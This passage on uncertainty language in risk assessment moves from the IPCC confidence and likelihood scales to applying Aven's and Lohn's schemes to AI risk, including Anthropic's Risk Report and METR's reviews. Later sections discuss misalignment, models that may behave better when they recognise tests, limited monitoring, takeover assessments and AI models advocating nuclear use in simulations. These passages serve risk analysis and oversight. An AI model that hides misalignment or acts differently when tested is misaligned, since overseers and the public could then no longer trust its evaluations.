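Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill have proposed a mathematical model that keeps both scales and gives each a distinct role. In their model, confidence applies to a statement of probability, not to the outcome alone. A team can therefore raise its confidence without new research by widening the range of probabilities. This resolves the apparent conflict over climate sensitivity, because the probability of a rise above 6 °C can be 0–10% with medium confidence and also 0–33% with high confidence.

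In *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, Harris explains the procedure using an example from Bradley, Helgeson and Hill. A team sorts a set of probability distributions for climate sensitivity by plausibility, with two in the top tier and three in the next. For a statement with medium confidence, the team consults only the top two. One gives a rise above 6 °C a probability of almost zero and the other gives it just under 0.1, so the team reports that such a rise is "very unlikely". For a statement with high confidence, the team must cover all five distributions, so the range of probabilities stays the same or gets wider.

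Harris argues that the IPCC could not apply this procedure coherently because of what the distributions represent. If they are candidates for an objective probability, confidence could be the IPCC authors' degree of belief that the set contains the right one. But the published distributions for climate sensitivity mostly express incomplete knowledge rather than physical randomness.

The distributions could instead be degrees of belief that the authors might reasonably hold given all the evidence. Harris finds this more plausible but sees two obstacles. Researchers have rarely combined all the evidence into one distribution, even for climate sensitivity, which they have studied unusually well. And nobody has a principled way to rank distributions that are all consistent with the same evidence. Helgeson and his co-authors say that confidence reflects the weight of evidence, but Harris replies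 that the weight cannot differ between distributions that all rest on the same evidence.

A team could avoid these obstacles by sorting the distributions it finds in published studies. Harris objects that each study usually covers only part of the evidence. One may rely on ancient climates and another on recent temperatures, so neither distribution represents what anyone should believe given all the evidence. The resulting ranges would then be arbitrary.

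Harris makes a strong case against using the model to generate findings. Helgeson, Bradley and Hill also suggest a more modest use, checking whether authors' existing statements are consistent with one another, and Harris's case against that is weaker. The climate sensitivity statements pass that check once confidence applies to the probabilities. Authors would still have to say what kind of probability they mean, as Aven and Renn demanded.

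Aven's scheme is simpler, because an assessor can give a range of probabilities and judge the supporting knowledge without ranking any distributions. But it provides no comparable test of consistency. In 2017, Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 guidance, and her colleagues proposed instead to drop the confidence scale and replace the ratings of evidence and agreement with five levels of scientific understanding.

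### The changed definition of risk

IPCC authors adopted a definition of risk that does not mention probability for the Sixth Assessment, completed in the early 2020s. Reisinger, Howden and colleagues (2020), in *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, define risk as "the potential for adverse consequences" for human or ecological systems. They explain that "potential" makes uncertainty, or incomplete knowledge, a key part of the concept. IPCC authors need not quantify the uncertainty but must give some sense of its nature and degree.

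This definition is much closer to Aven and Renn's view than the remark in the 2010 guidance was. Both definitions allow for risks that nobody can quantify, and both refer to values. The IPCC's also covers ecological systems that have no explicit value to humans, whereas Aven and Renn's refers to what humans value. Unlike Aven and Renn, Reisinger and colleagues call an adverse consequence that is sure to happen a trade-off rather than a risk, such as the extra electricity demand from more air conditioning.

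The resemblance does not show that Aven and Renn influenced the change. Reisinger and colleagues explain that the IPCC's working groups had used "risk" inconsistently and that earlier reports had focused on the impacts of climate change. They wanted a definition that also covered the risks of responding to climate change, such as the risk that a policy fails or has harmful side effects.

The two scales remained in use, and Reisinger and colleagues asked authors to apply them to both the consequences and the potential for those consequences to occur. They noted that a team might have high confidence that further warming will increase the risk to some system but only medium confidence in the projected amount of change.

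The Sixth Assessment again used the likelihood and confidence scales together in its finding on climate sensitivity. Its best estimate was 3 °C. It rated a value between 2.5 and 4 °C as likely and one between 2 and 5 °C as very likely, with only medium confidence in the upper end of the wider range. Combining several lines of evidence had narrowed the estimates.

### The Seventh Assessment

The IPCC began its seventh cycle in 2023, and its authors were still using the 2010 guidance in early 2026. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for two workshops in Reading that February, cites that guidance to explain how authors rate confidence. The IPCC has not endorsed the briefing. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews, which find and evaluate studies by set rules, could strengthen the assessment of uncertainty.

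Meanwhile, the IPCC has trained authors in the established approach. Every chapter team for a special report on cities received training in uncertainty language and the consistent treatment of risk, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025). The IPCC did not announce a new guidance note in that progress report or in its *Report by the Working Group I* (2026). The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the assessment's first full draft on the physical science for August to October.

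In *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues recommend basing confidence ratings on systematic reviews when IPCC authors assess how well climate policies have worked. The group includes Michael Mastrandrea, the lead author of the 2010 guidance. With systematic reviews, other researchers could retrace how a team reached its rating, and the ratings would depend less on unexplained expert judgement. The reviews would not by themselves settle whether confidence is a degree of belief or a judgement of the evidence.

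## How would their approach describe the risks of AI?

People who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have much less evidence to use than climate scientists, who can draw on decades of published research when they rate a finding. This is because AI changes within months and the worst outcomes its assessors worry about have never happened.

Aven has written about AI as a tool for analysing risk. *Artificial intelligence for risk analysis*, which he co-wrote with Stødle, Flage and colleagues (2025), divides the description of a risk into three tasks: characterising the consequences, characterising the uncertainty, and managing the knowledge behind both. The co-authors thought AI could do more of this work than it usually does, but concluded that neither risk analysis nor the decisions that follow it can be fully automated. They were concerned that AI might not represent uncertainty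 properly, and repeated Aven's view that an assessment should only inform a decision.

The first concern may fade as AI improves. In *Artificial Intelligence for Risk Analysis and the Risks of AI*, Bier, Borgonovo and colleagues summarise a study in which safety experts found the product risk assessments of several AI models inconsistent, generic and sometimes unrealistic, but those models are now long out of date. The second concern does not depend on how capable AI is, because it is about who should weigh what people value. Aven and Renn developed their definition for risks in general, so applying it to the dangers of AI itself takes some inference.

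### Definitions in law and standards

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, defines it as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which can be beneficial as well as harmful. Neither definition includes the knowledge the probability is based on, which the 1% figure hid in Aven's example of the divers. Aven and Renn's definition, by contrast, leaves out probability, which people need to rank one AI system above another.

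The wording of the definition matters less in practice than it might seem. NIST warns readers not to conclude that a risk is high or low just because they cannot measure it, and Aven would agree. The AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, so a company can tell whether the rules for those uses apply without calculating a probability. But the company must then manage the system's risks, and the definition is little help when nobody can justify a probability.

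Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, applies the short definition of risk used in the country's oil and gas industry, "consequences and uncertainty", which has been in the petroleum regulations since 2015. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, the engineer Elisabeth Lootz calls this definition especially valuable for AI because it puts more weight on uncertainty and the quality of knowledge. She concludes that AI requires more caution than established technologies. Lootz, Bergh and Heide had already argued in *Risk Management and Uncertainty of Artificial Intelligence in a High Hazard Industry* (2025) that the regulations' concept of uncertainty would become more important as companies introduced AI.

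Lootz worries that a model may become less accurate as conditions change from those in the data it was built on. Lootz also worries that developers from other industries may not understand how major accidents happen offshore, and that companies often assess each AI system separately without asking how several will work together. Many companies also rely on staff to step in when the AI fails, although research shows that people who monitor automated systems lose track of the situation and become less able to intervene.

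No company had reported an AI incident to Havtil when Lootz gave the interview. That is almost worthless as evidence of safety, because the industry had no criteria for reporting such incidents and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting within companies. If an analyst used the zero to estimate a frequency, Aven's form of description would reveal this weakness by requiring the analyst to explain the evidence behind the number.

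Havtil's experience also shows that a definition of risk does not by itself ensure good risk management. After the Norwegian wording had been in force for about ten years, the regulator still found weak risk management in the development and use of AI.

### One probability, many states of ignorance

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call "p(doom)", vary widely. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn (2026) cites a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. He quotes Aven's view that "probability has to be removed from the definition of risk", and notes that Aven was writing about risk in general. Lohn argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance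 and only slightly from randomness.

He explains the difference with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, and does not know what is on the other three. Lohn gives three answers about the next roll:

- **Belief** that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star.
- **Plausibility** of a star is 4/6, because only two sides certainly lack one.
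- **Probability** of a star is 1/3, if the unseen sides resemble the ones already seen.

Lohn writes the state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). For the die these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief equals C, Plausibility equals 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N).

With this formula, a probability of 0.25 can represent very different positions. An expert with C = 0.25, N = 0.75 and I = 0 claims to know everything relevant and gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.25. An expert with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996 has almost no evidence either way and gives it a Plausibility of 0.997. The sceptical and concerned groups could share a Belief in catastrophe of 0.0005 and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it, though Lohn does not think this was the case. The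 concerned group saw it as significant that more intelligent species had driven others extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

The more extreme of these examples depend on Lohn's formula, which ignores the size of I. An analyst could instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. The nearly ignorant expert would then have a probability of about 0.5, and an expert with a probability of 0.25 could have an I anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Lohn's general point still holds, since I can still vary within that range, but the range is much narrower.

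Plausibility is also easy to misread. For the nearly ignorant expert, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997, but the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 0.999. A policymaker who saw only the first figure could mistake a near-total lack of evidence for a strong warning. Lohn expects that alarmingly high figures may motivate more aggressive policy.

Combining experts' judgments is also difficult. Lohn imagines two experts, one 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%, and calculates their joint position under different interpretations of the remaining 85% and 80%. He uses two standard rules for handling conflict between experts. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, while Dempster's rule removes it and scales up whatever is left.

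| What the remainder means | Rule | Joint Belief | Joint Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Mostly ignorance, because the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Mostly ignorance, because the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

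The same two opening statements can lead to a joint Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Most of the spread comes from what the experts meant by the remainder, which supports Lohn's advice that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it. He admits that the rules can produce paradoxical results and that Belief and Plausibility, like probability, are attempts to quantify the unknowable.

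### Aven's alternative

Aven agrees with Lohn that a probability alone is not enough, but he does not turn ignorance into a number. Besides the statement about an unlikely scenario with relatively weak evidence, he offers three others in the University of Stavanger podcast for cases with large uncertainties:

- A scenario is not likely, and some evidence supports that.
- A scenario is plausible, because some evidence indicates that it may happen.
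- An event will kill between about 100 and 10,000 people, with rather high likelihood and moderately strong supporting knowledge.

In each case the analyst also presents the evidence. Aven applies the same rule even where data are plentiful. Commercial flying causes roughly 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights, but someone must still judge that the data are relevant before concluding that flying is safe.

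The two schemes use the word "plausible" very differently. Aven calls a scenario plausible if some evidence supports it. In Lohn's scheme, a scenario that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it. Aven's usage is closer to ordinary English, and it keeps a scenario from looking serious merely because researchers have neglected it. Lohn's numbers have the advantage that an analyst can combine them and trace a disagreement to its source. But an ignorance of 0.7 is a judgement, and readers cannot assess it unless the analyst explains where it came from, as Aven would require.

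### Describing the risk of misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a good test case because the company, which makes the AI model Claude, states its conclusions mostly in words rather than numbers. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

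The evaluation group METR reviewed that part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

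Aven's form could express these findings, together with the limitations that Anthropic lists, roughly as follows:

> Misalignment in Anthropic's models of July 2026 is unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. There is moderately strong evidence that the models lack the capabilities this would require, but only weak evidence that they are well aligned or that the company would notice if they were not. This judgement could be wrong if the models have abilities they did not show in tests, if they recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if some forms of misalignment are harder to find than it expects.

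METR did not use Aven's scale, so the grades "moderately strong" and "weak" are inferred from its conclusions. The description is still more useful than the word "low", because readers can see from it when to stop relying on the judgement. A judgement based on limited capabilities no longer holds once the models become more capable, whereas one based on good alignment might hold for several generations of models. The same applies to Seth Baum's 2025 assessment of the risk that AI takes over key decisions because, according to Bier and colleagues, he compared the capabilities a takeover would need with those of existing models.

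A fuller description would also explain how the pieces of evidence relate to one another. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four narrower judgements, two of which are "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four rest on separate evidence. In Lohn's example, two experts give estimates of 15% and 20%. If they are independent and have no ignorance, their estimates combine to about 4%, but if both have read the same articles, the joint figure should stay between 15% and 20%. Anthropic's four judgements may well share a weakness. If models behave better when they recognise a test, the company could have drawn the wrong conclusions both from its experience with earlier models and from its assessment of the new ones.

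The report also rates as "low" the risk that AI will speed up AI research dangerously. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company kept this rating but was less confident in it, because the models had become too capable for its best tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Aven's second judgement, of the knowledge behind a rating, should reveal when the evidence has weakened even though the rating has not changed.

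### The case for numbers

Verbal judgements are hard to compare because one assessor's "weak" may be another's "moderate". The IPCC's authors disagreed about what their scales meant even with written guidance. Some researchers therefore want more calculation in AI risk assessment. In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues proposed adapting probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants. That December, researchers led by the French non-profit SaferAI set out a quantitative method for modelling AI risks, in which analysts break a scenario into steps and estimate each one.

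Such a model works best for harms that occur often. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 cyberattacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs 1 million dollars. The expected loss is 20 million dollars a year. If an AI model raised the success rate to 5%, the expected loss would rise to 50 million. Researchers could then test how much the AI model helps an attacker and revise the figure. Lohn accepts that cyber intrusions are common enough for such statistics.

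For a catastrophe without precedent, the steps mostly help to locate a disagreement. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, someone who gives each a probability of about 76%, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall probability of 0.25. Someone who gives each about 25% gets 0.001. A threefold difference at each step could therefore explain the gap between the concerned and sceptical groups, and they could argue about each step separately. They could not use the model to settle who was right, and they might not both accept it, since Lohn reports that the sceptics doubted the usefulness of theoretical arguments with many steps.

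Precise measurements can also make a risk seem better understood than it is. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models advocated using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. To estimate the risk of a real nuclear war from this figure, an analyst would have to know how real crises develop and how far leaders would defer to AI, and nobody does. Aven's approach allows the analyst to use the figure, but only if they report these gaps with it. An analyst can combine a quantified model with a judgement of the knowledge behind each input, and for cyberattacks the combination seems better than either alone.

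Numerical probabilities are easier to audit only when people can eventually compare them with what happens. A forecaster who gives many events a probability of 10% can check whether about a tenth of them occur. Nobody can check a probability of 0.25 for human extinction that way. For such risks, outsiders can only examine the evidence, and AI companies hold much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers advance. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

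Secrecy is a serious problem for Aven's approach, because his model statements depend on the analyst being able to show the evidence. It can also change the judgement. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues rated Anthropic's monitoring as weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the public report left out. A reader with only the public version could have followed Aven's method carefully and still overrated the company's safeguards. Giving independent reviewers access to the evidence would have helped that reader, but putting the judgement into numbers would not have.

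### Where AI fits in Renn's classes

AI as a whole does not fit any one of Renn's four classes, just as nanotechnology did not. The following placements are inferences from his definitions. Bier and colleagues describe a swarm of ten robots that engineers at the University of Bristol built to run a public cloakroom. The risk that a robot bumps into a visitor is close to simple, and ordinary safety standards can deal with it. AI-assisted cyberattacks are a complex risk, with many interacting causes but enough data for experts to argue over. The risks of AI on an oil platform are uncertain, by Havtil's account. Using AI to screen job applicants raises normative ambiguity, because people disagree about what fair treatment requires even when they agree on what the software does.

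Misalignment in the most advanced models looks both uncertain and ambiguous. The related risk from automated research also seems to involve what Renn calls interpretative ambiguity, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence on AI research had several plausible interpretations.

For uncertain risks, Renn recommends containment and small, reversible steps. An oil company can follow this advice by trying an AI system on one task while keeping the old equipment in service. The advice is harder for a developer of advanced models to follow. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, so a step that looks small could turn out to be large. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is also irreversible because the developer cannot recall the copies.

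Caution also has drawbacks. Aven warns in the podcast that people who think too much about surprises could become so risk-averse that "nothing good would happen". How much caution is justified depends on values, and Renn would involve the affected public in deciding that for an ambiguous risk. Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Whether that risk is tolerable, given AI's benefits, is a separate judgement in Renn's framework, and neither a company nor its reviewers can make it for everyone else who would bear the risk.
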